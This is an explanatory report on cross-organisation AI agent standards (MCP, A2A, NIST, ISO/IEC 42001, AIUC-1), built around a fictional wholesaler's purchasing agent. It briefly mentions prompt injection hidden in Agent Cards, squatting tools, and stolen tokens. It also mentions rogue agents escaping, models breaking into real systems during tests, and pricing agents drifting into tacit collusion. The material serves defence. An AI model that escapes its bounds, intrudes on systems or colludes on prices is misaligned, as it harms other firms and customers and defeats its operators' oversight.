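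Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article, that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Two of the ten practices do take victims into account. One is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary and addressed to the organisation running the agent. If that agent enters another firm's systems, the firm still depends on the organisation to notice, admit what happened and share its logs. If hundreds of escapes did go unreported over the summer, many victims may not know that anything happened.

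The wholesaler can treat its own suppliers better than that. It could put a phone number in every email PUR-01 sends, so that a supplier who receives a strange order can reach someone who can stop the agent. After an incident, Hale could send each affected supplier the log entries that concern it, without waiting to be asked. A supplier's agent could also harm the wholesaler by flooding its mail server or changing an order. The wholesaler should keep its own record of incoming requests, because the supplier's logs may be incomplete or the supplier may refuse to share them.

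## Which standards connect agents across organisations, and what do they leave open?

So far PUR-01 has dealt with suppliers by email and through their ordering sites. Suppose Alder, one of the wholesaler's oven suppliers, now has its own sales agent. The two agents need a common format for requests and replies, and each firm needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. Published standards cover the format well and identity fairly well. They mostly leave the firms to decide who had authority to buy and what happens when an order goes wrong.

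### Three kinds of standard

People use the phrase "agent standards" for three different things.

| Kind | What it standardises | Examples | What it does for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | How software makes a request and gets a reply | MCP, A2A | PUR-01 can ask Alder's agent for a quote without custom-built software |
| Identity and payment | How software proves whom it acts for and what they authorised | OAuth, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Alder can check that a request came from the wholesaler |
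| Management | How a firm runs its AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Alder can see that the wholesaler has policies, audits and assigned roles |

A firm can meet one kind of standard and fail another. Alder could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even though its agent cannot exchange messages with PUR-01. A firm may also never read its agent's logs, even if the agent follows A2A perfectly. A supplier that advertises "A2A support" therefore tells customers only that its agent can connect.

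### MCP connects an agent to tools

Anthropic released MCP in 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts it. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) names David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky as lead maintainers and reports that the current version came out on 28 July 2026.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents. The wholesaler could use one to give agents access to its stock records. PUR-01's software would request a list of the server's tools, then call one, such as "check stock", with an oven's product code. The server would run the tool and return the result.

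MCP uses OAuth for authentication. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires a server to publish the location of the login server that issues its tokens. The agent's software must also identify itself to that login server, and MCP now recommends using a web address where the software's owner publishes its details and public keys. With this address, the wholesaler doesn't have to register PUR-01 separately with every partner.

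The July version changed a lot. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) and the maintainers' post about the release candidate include four changes that matter to a deployer:

- **No more sessions.** An agent used to open a session with a server, and later requests depended on it. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it.
- **Visible tool names.** Requests sent over the web must name the tool in a header, outside the main message. A firm's gateway can therefore block "place order" without reading the rest, and servers reject a request if the header and the message disagree.
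- **No built-in logging in future.** The maintainers have marked MCP's own logging feature for removal and recommend OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software.
- **Slower removals.** A feature now stays for at least 12 months after the maintainers announce that it will go.

Another change could cause double orders. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the agent's software must resend the request under a new number. If the first request had already placed an order, the second could place another. The wholesaler's ordering tool should therefore require a separate order number and refuse to process the same order number twice.

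The July version also tightened authorisation. For example, if a login server identifies itself in its response, the agent's software must check that this is the server it expected, which makes it harder for an attacker to substitute another. But the Agentic AI Foundation says the changes add no fundamentally new concepts. MCP therefore still depends on OAuth, including the parts that suit agents badly, such as broad permissions.

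### A2A connects one agent to another

With MCP, PUR-01 calls a tool and gets a result. Alder's agent is harder to use as a tool, because it may ask questions, suggest a different oven or take two days to reply. Google designed A2A for this kind of exchange.

According to *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's (2026) guide for developers, Google published the A2A protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged a competing protocol into it in August 2025. Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026, and A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

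A2A standardises four main things:

- An **Agent Card** is a file that describes an agent, its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts.
- A **task** is a piece of work with its own number and a current state, such as working, waiting for an answer or completed.
- A **message** carries text, files or structured data between the agents.
- An **artifact** is what a task produces, such as a quote or an order confirmation.

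PUR-01 has no access to the tools, memory or plans of Alder's agent. This protects Alder's business secrets, but it also prevents the wholesaler from checking how the agent arrived at a price.

PUR-01 can find the agent by looking for the card at a fixed address on Alder's website, consulting a catalogue of agents or using an address that the IT manager, Sam Ortiz, has entered. The A2A specification requires encrypted connections for live use, and Alder's agent must authenticate every request. PUR-01 must get its credentials separately, by whatever method the two firms arrange.

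An attacker could copy Alder's card and change only the address, so that PUR-01 sends its orders to the attacker. Version 1.0 sets exact rules for signing cards, which lets software detect such a change. But signing is optional, and as Ghumare points out, a valid signature shows only that the card hasn't changed since it was signed. The wholesaler still has to decide whether the signing key belongs to the Alder it knows. A card's descriptions can also contain a prompt injection, which PUR-01's model may read. Ortiz could avoid much of this risk by checking each supplier's card and key himself and blocking PUR-01 from contacting any other agent.

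Version 1.0 also changed the message format, which broke software written for the previous version, 0.3. Some development kits handle both versions, but the JavaScript kit for 1.0 arrived four months after the specification. If a request doesn't state its version, the receiving agent must treat it as a 0.3 request. The wholesaler should ask Alder which version its agent uses, because "supports A2A" could mean either.

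### Protocols for buying and paying

A2A has no fixed fields for a shopping basket or a payment, so other protocols add them. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes an agent buying an ingredient that a restaurant urgently needs. The agent reads the restaurant's inventory through MCP and discusses price and delivery with suppliers' agents through A2A. Once it has chosen a supplier, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) structures the checkout, and AP2 provides verifiable proof that somebody authorised the purchase.

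UCP and AP2 can both work as A2A extensions, which an agent lists on its card. Extensions are optional unless the card marks them as required, in which case both agents must support them. Google Cloud and PayPal are among the companies working on such payments. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a separate checkout protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025, so a supplier may have to support more than one protocol.

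The wholesaler buys on account and its finance staff pay later, so PUR-01 has no immediate use for a payment protocol. Alder still has the problem that AP2 addresses, because it is about to ship ovens at an agent's request and needs to know that someone at the wholesaler agreed to buy them.

### One order, message by message

Suppose the wholesaler needs 12 ovens. Alder's catalogue lists them at $395 each, or $4,740 in total, just below the $5,000 at which a director has to sign.

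| What happens | What the protocol settles | What it leaves to the firms |
|---|---|---|
| PUR-01 checks the oven stock through MCP | The format of the request and the result | Whether the stock figure is right |
| It fetches the card of Alder's agent | Where to find the card and which fields it has | Whether the card's claims are true |
| It logs in | Alder's agent must authenticate every request | How PUR-01 gets its credentials, and what it may do with them |
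| It asks for a price for 12 ovens | The format of the message; the reply is an answer or a numbered task | Whether the message is an enquiry or an order |
| Alder's agent replies that the oven is out of stock and offers a newer model at $425 | A state in which the task waits for PUR-01's answer | Whether the oven really is out of stock, and whether the new total is within PUR-01's limit |
| PUR-01 accepts, and Alder's agent asks for proof of approval | A state in which the task waits for authorisation | Who may approve, what the approval covers and how long it lasts |
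| Alder's agent sends a confirmation and marks the task as completed | The task is over and takes no more messages | Whether there is a contract, and who pays if something is wrong |

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that an A2A message has no field for the skill or action the sender wants, so Alder's agent has to work this out from the text. If PUR-01 asks for a price by writing "We need 12 ovens by 18 December", Alder's agent could reasonably treat the message as an order.

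The missing field also makes it harder for the wholesaler to apply its own rules. Its gateway can block an MCP request by tool name, but an A2A message has no tool name to check. The two firms could agree on an extension that labels each message "enquiry" or "order". AGNTCY warns that such a label must only narrow what the sender may do, because otherwise an agent could gain authority just by claiming it. A simpler safeguard is for the wholesaler's ordering system to check the approval and send all orders itself, and for Alder to treat anything else from PUR-01 as an enquiry.

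**Spending limits.** The newer ovens cost $5,100, so the order now needs a director's signature. A2A does not transmit the wholesaler's spending limit, and Alder's agent would not normally have it. The ordering system has to recalculate the total after every change and hold the order until Ruth Hale, the operations director, signs.

**Authority.** When Alder's agent asks for proof of approval, PUR-01 can pass the request to the manager and Hale. If PUR-01 were working for another agent, it could pass the request up the chain until it reached a person. The current draft of the specification explicitly leaves open what the approval covers, how long it lasts and how to cancel it. It also rules out assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task. The firms therefore need to agree beforehand whether Hale must approve again if, for example, Alder's agent then adds $150 for delivery.

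AGNTCY outlines a short-lived digital approval that would name the person, the agent, the task and the permitted action, but its own software does not issue these approvals yet. AGNTCY has an interest in stressing this gap because it promotes its software as a way to fill it, but the specification does leave authorisation logic to each firm. Until a common format exists, the wholesaler could give Alder a list of approvers and have its ordering system sign each approved order with a key that Alder knows.

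**Truthfulness.** An agent can follow A2A exactly while sending false information. Alder's agent may have misread its own stock record, or Alder may have told it to push the more expensive oven. The mistake can also start at the wholesaler. If PUR-01 asks for 360 ovens because it read 400 as 40, its request to Alder's agent will still be valid under A2A. Each firm therefore has to check important claims against a source that the other firm's agent doesn't control. The manager could phone Alder about the missing ovens, or compare the offer with Birch's price for a similar model.

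**Logs.** The task number lets the two firms match their records of the order, but each firm sees only what its own agent did and the messages the two agents exchanged. PUR-01 can ask Alder's agent for a task's earlier messages but may receive fewer than it requests, so the wholesaler should store every message itself. It should also expect duplicates, because an agent that sends status updates to a partner's web address may deliver the same one twice.

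**Disputes.** A2A's cancel request applies to the agent's task, not the sale. Alder's agent must try to stop a task that is still running, but may fail, and it returns an error if the task is already complete. If the manager notices an hour after the confirmation that the new ovens don't fit the wholesaler's shelves, PUR-01 cannot undo the order with a cancel request. Whether Alder must accept the cancellation depends on the contract between the firms. A "completed" status means that the agent has marked its own work as finished, not that Alder has shipped the ovens.

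The firms can settle most of these points in an ordinary purchasing agreement. Many suppliers already have terms for late changes, wrong deliveries and returns, though these may assume a person placed the order.

### Who writes the standards

The Agentic AI Foundation, which began in December 2025, hosts both connection protocols and other open projects for agents. In February the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new Gold members and 79 new Silver members, and appointed David Nalley to chair its governing board. The new Gold members included American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Huawei, as well as software companies such as ServiceNow and UiPath.

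MCP and A2A rely on older internet standards from other bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth and is drafting a method of identifying an agent's software by a web address. MCP already recommends this method, although the IETF's version is still a draft. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two more IETF groups. One is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites, which could help Alder's ordering site tell PUR-01 from an impostor. The other is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but it will not enforce those preferences.

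Individuals can submit IETF drafts, so a draft does not necessarily represent the IETF's position. For example, one individual draft on the IETF site argues that A2A lacks the central directory of agents that large companies need. This describes a gap fairly, but the draft does not commit the IETF to filling it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the standard for verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that other firms can check. AGNTCY uses them for its "badges", which show who published an agent. W3C also maintains a format for tracing a request through several systems, and MCP now specifies how to carry trace data in that format. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and MCP's maintainers aligned the protocol more closely with it in July.

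Flanagan finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than people might expect with so many bodies involved. The practical difficulty for most deployers is that a single order depends on standards that different bodies revise at different times.

### What NIST has delivered

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three strands of work. NIST will support industry in writing agent standards and promote US leadership in international standards bodies. It will encourage communities that develop and maintain open-source protocols. It will also advance research on agent security and identity.

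NIST therefore mostly plans to help others write the connection standards. Its own publications on agents in 2026 include the following:

| Publication | Status in early December |
|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | Closed to comments on 9 March |
| Concept paper on agent identity | Closed to comments on 2 April |
| Blog posts on agent identity, in August and October | Published, as discussion and not as requirements |
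| Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions, with NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, published in October; voluntary |
| Classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them | Draft, published on 9 November |

The last item gives developers and deployers a shared vocabulary for attacks, which could make security clauses in contracts more precise. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on it until 18 December, so its terms may still change. The October practices and the November draft both concern agents, whether or not NIST counts them as products of the initiative. None of the publications in the table covers how Ortiz would connect PUR-01 to Alder's agent.

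NIST's work could still affect the wholesaler. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what customers demand of suppliers and what regulators expect, particularly in finance. A hotel chain that buys from the wholesaler might use a questionnaire to ask suppliers whether they follow NIST's practices, and refuse to buy from those that don't.

### Do open protocols prevent lock-in?

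Supporters argue that open protocols give customers more choice. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) presents the foundation as an "open, neutral home" for agent technology. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains the commercial argument that, with common protocols, firms don't have to build each connection themselves and can choose providers on cost or performance. If the wholesaler replaced PUR-01 with a competitor's product that also used A2A, Alder might not have to change anything.

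Ghumare makes the more modest claim that open governance doesn't spare users from disruption. Version 1.0 of A2A broke existing software even though the protocol already belonged to the Linux Foundation. But the foundation publishes its technical meetings, so firms at least know where people will argue about the next change, whereas a company that owns a protocol outright can change it whenever it likes.

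There is good reason to doubt that the foundation's neutrality gives everyone an equal say. Google and Anthropic made the basic design choices before they gave their protocols away. The founding organisations when A2A moved to the Linux Foundation included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, all of which sell software or cloud services to businesses. The foundation says its members help to "shape standards". The wholesaler's only IT manager would have to fit this work around keeping the tills running, whereas large software companies can assign engineers to it full time.

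The membership is mixed enough that control by a single company is unlikely. American Express and JPMorgan Chase are major buyers of software, and their interests will sometimes differ from those of the cloud providers. Huawei is also a member, so the foundation is not purely an American project, although NIST's stated aims for its own initiative include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The large members could still agree with each other on something that doesn't suit a small firm, such as how quickly everyone must move to a new version.

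Lock-in could also come from what the protocols leave out. A2A provides no standard registry of agents, no shared definitions of skills and no common record of approvals, so providers will sell their own. If the wholesaler keeps its approval history and supplier list in a format that only the software company's product can read, changing products will be expensive even if the old and new products both use A2A.

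Adoption figures don't settle the argument. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporters and live use in several industries. But an organisation can support a protocol without using it much, and even heavy use does not show that customers can leave a provider cheaply. Better evidence would be what switching providers has cost firms, or a record of whose proposals the maintainers accepted and rejected.

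The wholesaler is probably better off with A2A than with each supplier's private format, even if large companies have most of the influence over the standard. The wholesaler can limit its dependence by keeping its approvals, supplier list and order history in its own systems, in a format that another product could import.

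## What must be ready before a firm connects its agents or joins a standards body?

A firm can use a standard without helping to write it, and most do. If the wholesaler connects PUR-01 to Alder's sales agent through A2A, another firm's software can affect the wholesaler's data and money, so most of the preparation is technical. Suppose a trade group also invites the wholesaler to help write an A2A extension that labels each message as an enquiry or an order. Sam Ortiz, the IT manager, would then meet with competitors and could give away patents or company secrets. Joining the group doesn't open any systems to outsiders, so the preparation he needs is mostly legal.

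### Controls on an outside connection

The wholesaler's internal limits still apply to orders that PUR-01 agrees with Alder's agent, but the wholesaler cannot inspect or switch off that agent. IMDA also warns that outcomes are harder to test when agents cross organisational boundaries. The wholesaler therefore needs further controls.

| Control | At the wholesaler | What can go wrong without it |
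|---|---|---|
| Approved list of outside servers and agents | PUR-01 can reach only Alder's agent and two catalogue servers | It orders from an impostor with a similar name |
| Separate identity for outside dealings | PUR-01 has a key that works only with Alder | A thief who copies the key can also open the stock records |
| Data that may never leave | Other suppliers' prices, sales forecasts and staff records | Alder learns that the warehouse is nearly empty and raises its price |
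| Spending limit | $9,000 a week with Alder | Many small orders add up to a large one |
| Agreed logs and clocks | Both firms keep every message for a year and use the same time source | Nobody can show whether PUR-01 accepted an offer before it expired |
| Contact for incidents | Each firm names a person and a deputy with phone numbers | Alder's agent confirms wrong orders all weekend |
| Way to disconnect | Ortiz can block Alder without affecting other suppliers | He has to stop all of PUR-01's orders to stop Alder's |

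**Approved lists.** ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a name close to a legitimate one. They also note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A server that advertises "the most trusted oven prices" could therefore attract PUR-01 even if its prices are wrong. With an approved list of exact addresses, PUR-01 never has to choose between unknown tools. An approved tool can still become unsafe, because some tools load new software while they run. IMDA recommends running any code from an MCP server in a sandbox.

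**Identity.** Attackers can impersonate an agent by stealing its keys, which is easier when several agents share the same keys or the firm never changes them. The agencies recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates before they exchange anything. The wholesaler also has to decide which credential issuers to trust for each purpose. PUR-01 should accept a message sent in the name of "Alder's credit manager" only if it comes with a credential from an issuer approved for that purpose. Joshi and colleagues' system can apply such a rule, and it checks messages between agents in the same way as tool calls, so a firm can keep one set of rules for both.

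IMDA suggests filtering sensitive data at the MCP connection and having agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. PUR-01 could send only a product code, a quantity and a delivery date. A request for 40 ovens by Friday would still suggest that the wholesaler is desperate, so the manager should have to approve unusually urgent requests before PUR-01 sends them.

**Spending limits.** Terminal 3, which sells data privacy technology, sets a new ceiling each time its payroll agent runs. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a signed credential that limits the total transfer to the base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. IMDA gives no results, but a spending ceiling doesn't require special hardware. If the wholesaler expects to buy $8,000 of ovens from Alder this week, the manager could set a ceiling of $9,000 in the ordering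 system. The ceiling has to cover purchases through Alder's agent, website and email combined, or PUR-01 could spend $9,000 through each.

**Logs and clocks.** Suppose Alder's agent offers 12 ovens at $395 each until 5 p.m., after which the price is $425. The wholesaler's log shows that PUR-01 accepted at 4:58 p.m., but Alder's log shows that the message arrived at 5:03 p.m. Either the message took five minutes or one of the clocks is wrong, and the order costs $360 more if the later time counts. The firms can avoid this dispute by setting their clocks from the same public time service and agreeing whether the time of sending or arrival counts.

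The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. Two companies may not trust each other to keep it, so each could keep its own log and send the other a hash of it every night. If Alder later changed an entry, its log would no longer match the hash the wholesaler had stored.

Ortiz should practise cutting Alder off before he has to do it in an emergency. In the test, he should block PUR-01's messages to Alder, refuse messages from Alder's agent, and check that orders with other suppliers still go through.

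### What connected firms should agree

The wholesaler can set up some of these controls alone, but others require Alder's cooperation. Controls can be missed when two firms share the work, as happened in Anthropic's tests in which models broke into real systems. The Record reports that Anthropic traced the first three incidents it disclosed to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left the machines open to the internet. The affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions themselves. A written agreement, though not enough to close the internet connection, could have named which firm had to close it and which had to check.

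The wholesaler already has a contract with the company that sold it PUR-01. It needs a separate agreement with Alder, which could settle the following:

- **Losses.** Who pays if an agent misstates a price or orders the wrong quantity? For example, either firm could cancel within 24 hours, and the firm whose agent made the mistake could pay for shipping.
- **Changes.** Each firm gives 14 days' notice before it changes its agent's model or protocol version, so that the other can test the connection.
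- **Incidents.** Each firm phones the other within four hours and shares the log entries for the affected orders.
- **Use of data.** Alder may use PUR-01's messages to fill orders, but not to train models or predict how much the wholesaler would pay.
- **Security tests.** Neither firm attacks the other's agent without written permission that lists the systems it may test.
- **Ending the connection.** Either firm can disconnect immediately. Accepted orders stand until people at the two firms cancel them.

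If Alder refuses to negotiate, the wholesaler could use Alder's agent only for enquiries and have the manager place the orders himself.

### How MSD and Stability Solutions limit exposure

According to IMDA, the drug company MSD requires agents built into the software it buys to stay within their own vendor's systems by default. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents on their own platforms, but may not have tested everything an agent could do across several platforms. Standards for connecting agents across platforms are also still immature.

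Suppose the wholesaler's accounting package includes an agent that sorts invoices. Under MSD's rule, the agent could work on invoices inside the package but could not read the firm's email or place orders, so finance staff might have to copy some figures by hand. PUR-01 would need an exception, because a software company built it and it acts in the wholesaler's systems and on suppliers' sites. The wholesaler can justify this exception because it has tested those connections. IMDA doesn't report how many exceptions MSD makes, so it is unclear how much useful work the rule prevents.

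Stability Solutions had a different problem. Its internal agents work best with access to as much company information as possible, which would be dangerous in an agent that talks to strangers. When it built Howard, its first public-facing agent, to answer questions about the company, it added three controls that IMDA describes:

| Control | How it helps | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Howard has its own memory, with information selected for its role | It cannot reveal what it has never received | Other agents select the information and could include a secret |
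| Employees check outsiders' messages before Howard receives them | They can remove prompt injections and intrusive questions | It takes time, and people miss things |
| Howard has explicit guardrails and a defined personality | They make it less likely to disclose secrets | If they are only instructions, an attacker may get around them |

The separate memory is the most useful control to copy, but a person should check what goes into it. Stability expects to stop checking messages by hand as Howard improves. It should base that decision on how many attacks Howard resists without help, because a long period without leaks might only mean that the employees had removed every attack.

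### Two breaches through connected software

In August 2025, attackers stole data through Drift, an AI chat product from the software company Salesloft. Businesses used Drift to talk to visitors on their websites, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they stored customer records. The attackers obtained Drift's OAuth tokens, used them to copy records from Salesforce, and searched those records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security researchers estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations.

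The tokens were valid, so Salesforce's ordinary login checks did not stop the attackers. Narrower permissions could have reduced the damage, because a chat product may need to add a new sales contact but rarely needs to export years of support messages. Short-lived tokens would have given the attackers less time, provided that they couldn't renew them. Customers could also have kept passwords out of support messages. Okta, which sells login software, reported that attackers had tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

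MSD's default would have blocked the link between Drift and Salesforce. But a sales team's chat product is much less useful without customer records, so many firms would probably have made an exception. Those firms would still have needed narrow permissions and a restriction on network addresses.

The second breach was at a company with far more security staff than the wholesaler. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 by exploiting flaws in third-party business software. Cathedral said the agents found ways to access salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had earlier tried for several days to breach Anthropic's own software and failed.

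Anthropic confirmed that the researchers reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic account records. The researchers did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights, and keeping that data apart from ordinary business systems may have limited the damage. Yildirim doesn't identify the flaws, so it is unclear whether a software update, narrower permissions or better separation would have kept the agents out.

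The companies also disagree about the test itself. Anthropic has a programme that rewards researchers who find flaws, but it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet (October 2026). The wholesaler and Alder should therefore agree what a tester must report, as well as which systems the tester may enter. Without a full list of what a tester opened, Ortiz could not tell whose data to check or which passwords to change.

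### What certificates prove

Before connecting, Alder and the wholesaler may each want evidence that the other manages its agents properly. Either firm could present a certificate from an outside auditor.

An independent certification body audits firms against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It usually starts with the firm's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. At the wholesaler, an auditor might choose PUR-01 from the agent register, ask Ruth Hale, the operations director, for its risk assessment, and check whether she completed the last review on time. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between.

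Such an auditor would not normally test PUR-01 by sending it a hidden instruction. State of AI, an anonymous website, also says that certification covers how an organisation manages AI, not how each agent behaves. Alder could have a certificate that covers its warehouse forecasting but not its sales agent, so the wholesaler should read the certificate's scope before relying on it.

AIUC-1, a newer standard for agents themselves, has about 50 requirements and comes from AIUC, a start-up that also insures AI agents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent fail. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against the standard, describes a review of the agent's live code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands of hostile prompts. BSI and Sensiba both sell AIUC-1 services,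 so they have a reason to present the standard favourably.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | An organisation's management of AI | An agent product |
| What an auditor examines | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits and whether staff follow the rules | Code, configuration, logs and the results of attacks on the agent |
| What a customer still doesn't know | Whether a particular agent works well | Whether the agent is equally safe with the customer's own data and tools |

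AIUC-1's requirement B006 is to prevent agents from taking unauthorised actions. Joshi and colleagues point out that the standard specifies what a firm must control but not how software should enforce it. The wholesaler should therefore ask whether the product enforces limits outside the language model and whether the wholesaler can set those limits itself. A certified product could still place a $50,000 order if nobody at the wholesaler had entered the $5,000 limit.

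The date of a certificate also matters because AIUC-1 changes every quarter. State of AI reports that the update for the first quarter of 2026 added MCP security, third-party risks and controls on agent identity. An earlier certificate may not cover these risks, which arise when agents connect. The wholesaler should ask which versions of the standard and the agent the certificate covers, which tools the testers connected and what failures they found.

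The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, recommends it particularly for regulated industries and for organisations whose customers demand evidence of AI governance. The wholesaler bought PUR-01 as a finished product, so it makes more sense for the software company to seek the certificate. The wholesaler would still have to test its own settings and connections.

### The link to insurance

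AIUC connects its standard to insurance. At its launch, the company said that agents that passed the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers can pay less to insure a car with airbags (co-founder quoted in Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 it issued a policy to ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements, and traditional insurers back it.

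The wholesaler should find out whom such a policy protects. Any insurance the software company has may cover claims against that company but not the wholesaler's bill for 360 unwanted ovens. The wholesaler also needs to know the maximum payment, the exclusions, and whether the policy still applies after it adds a tool.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited auditors review the evidence. AIUC earns more if more agents pass, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because bond issuers paid for the ratings. AIUC argues that it would lose money if it insured unsafe agents. That incentive is real, but weaker if other insurers bear most of the losses. Published figures on certified agents' failures and insurance claims would be better evidence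 than either argument.

### Rules for taking part in a standards body

The wholesaler can influence a standard without joining a standards body. NIST takes written comments on its drafts, and it planned listening sessions from April 2026 on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. Anyone can take part in an IETF working group's public discussions. Ortiz has no time to attend committee meetings, so a short comment explaining why suppliers confuse enquiries with orders could be more useful than a committee seat.

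If the wholesaler does join the trade group, it should settle several matters before the first meeting.

Ortiz could explain technical problems and suggest wording without asking anyone. He should need Hale's approval before promising that the wholesaler will adopt the extension, and the managing director's approval before signing a membership or patent agreement. People take part in the IETF as individuals, so he should make clear there when he is giving his own opinion.

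Standards bodies often require participants to make promises about patents that a design would use. W3C generally requires working group participants to license such patents free of charge unless they exclude them by a deadline. The IETF requires people to disclose relevant patents they know about when they contribute. Many open-source projects, including A2A, use the Apache 2.0 licence, under which contributors license any of their patents that their contributions use.

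A careless statement to a standards body can limit a firm's patent rights. In the 1990s, Dell's representative in a group writing a computer hardware standard certified that he knew of no Dell patent that the design would infringe. After manufacturers adopted the design, Dell asserted a patent against them. The US Federal Trade Commission intervened, and in 1996 Dell agreed not to enforce the patent against firms that used the standard. The wholesaler may have no patents, but it could still cause trouble by contributing code that belongs to the company that sold it PUR-01, so Ortiz should check who owns anything he submits.

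**Confidentiality.** Standards discussions are often public and stay online for years. If Ortiz said that the wholesaler approves orders under $500 automatically, an attacker would know to send false invoices for $490. He should use invented figures instead. If the group keeps its drafts private, he should not paste them into an outside AI service without permission.

**Competition law.** The trade group will include rival wholesalers. They may discuss how a message should show a price, but not what the price should be, which customers to serve or which suppliers to avoid. Each meeting should have an agenda and minutes, and Ortiz should object and leave if the conversation turns to prices.

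The technical work can also harm a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people from one manufacturer helped obtain an official letter suggesting that a rival's boiler safety device did not meet the society's code, and the manufacturer's sales staff then used the letter against the rival. The US Supreme Court held the society itself liable under competition law. If the trade group must decide whether Birch's agent meets its standard, people from Birch's competitors should not make that decision alone.

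Someone has to turn draft standards into changes to the firm's software. After each meeting, Ortiz could write one page on what changed, which systems it affects and when the group will decide. He should also try drafts on saved messages from PUR-01. If a draft made the "order" label optional, for example, he could check what the ordering system does when the label is missing and report any problem before the group publishes the standard. The wholesaler has only one IT manager, so it may be cheaper to have the software company attend the meetings and send Ortiz the drafts that affect PUR-01.

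### Could rivals' agents raise prices together?

Competing firms' agents may also keep prices high even if the firms never discuss prices in a meeting. IMDA warns that pricing agents could observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to cooperate. Researchers have studied this in older pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models.

Suppose the wholesaler and a rival each use a pricing agent to sell the same oven, which costs each firm $395. Both charge $500 and sell ten a week, for a profit of $1,050 each. If the wholesaler cuts its price to $480 and gains five sales from the rival, its profit rises to $1,275. But if the rival's agent matches the cut within a minute, both firms still sell ten, and each earns only $850. An agent that learns from these results may stop cutting prices. It may also learn that the rival follows its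 price increases.

Competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, but a firm can usually respond independently to prices it sees in public. Agents make this distinction harder to apply because they can respond to each other thousands of times without any conversation recognisable as an agreement. A shared standard could make these responses easier if it gave every seller instant access to its rivals' current prices. To avoid this, a trade group can standardise the format of a quote without creating a common price feed, and each seller can send quotes only to the customer who asked.

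Suppliers could also use the purchasing agent to coordinate prices if PUR-01 regularly passed Alder's planned prices to Birch and Birch's to Alder. The wholesaler's ban on sharing confidential prices helps prevent this, though a buyer can normally mention one supplier's offer to get a better price from another. The wholesaler should also ask any company that sells it a pricing agent whether the product uses other customers' confidential data, because two rivals could end up taking advice from the same system. If the wholesaler uses a pricing agent, a person should check whether costs or demand explain the agent's price rises.

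## Do early adopters gain or lose?

Before PUR-01 exchanges messages with Alder's agent, the wholesaler has to pay for tests, software limits, a contract and a good deal of Sam Ortiz's time. Most of its rivals have paid for none of this. Going first could put the wholesaler ahead, or it could leave the wholesaler paying to find mistakes that its rivals then avoid. Economists have studied this choice for firms that enter new markets, adopt technical standards or certify their management, and their results are less encouraging than the phrase "first-mover advantage" suggests.

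### What an early firm can gain

The most dependable gain for early adopters is probably what they learn from using the agent. After six months of live use, the wholesaler knows which suppliers' catalogues PUR-01 misreads and which of its own rules block harmless orders. A rival can't look up these details, because they depend on the wholesaler's own suppliers and systems.

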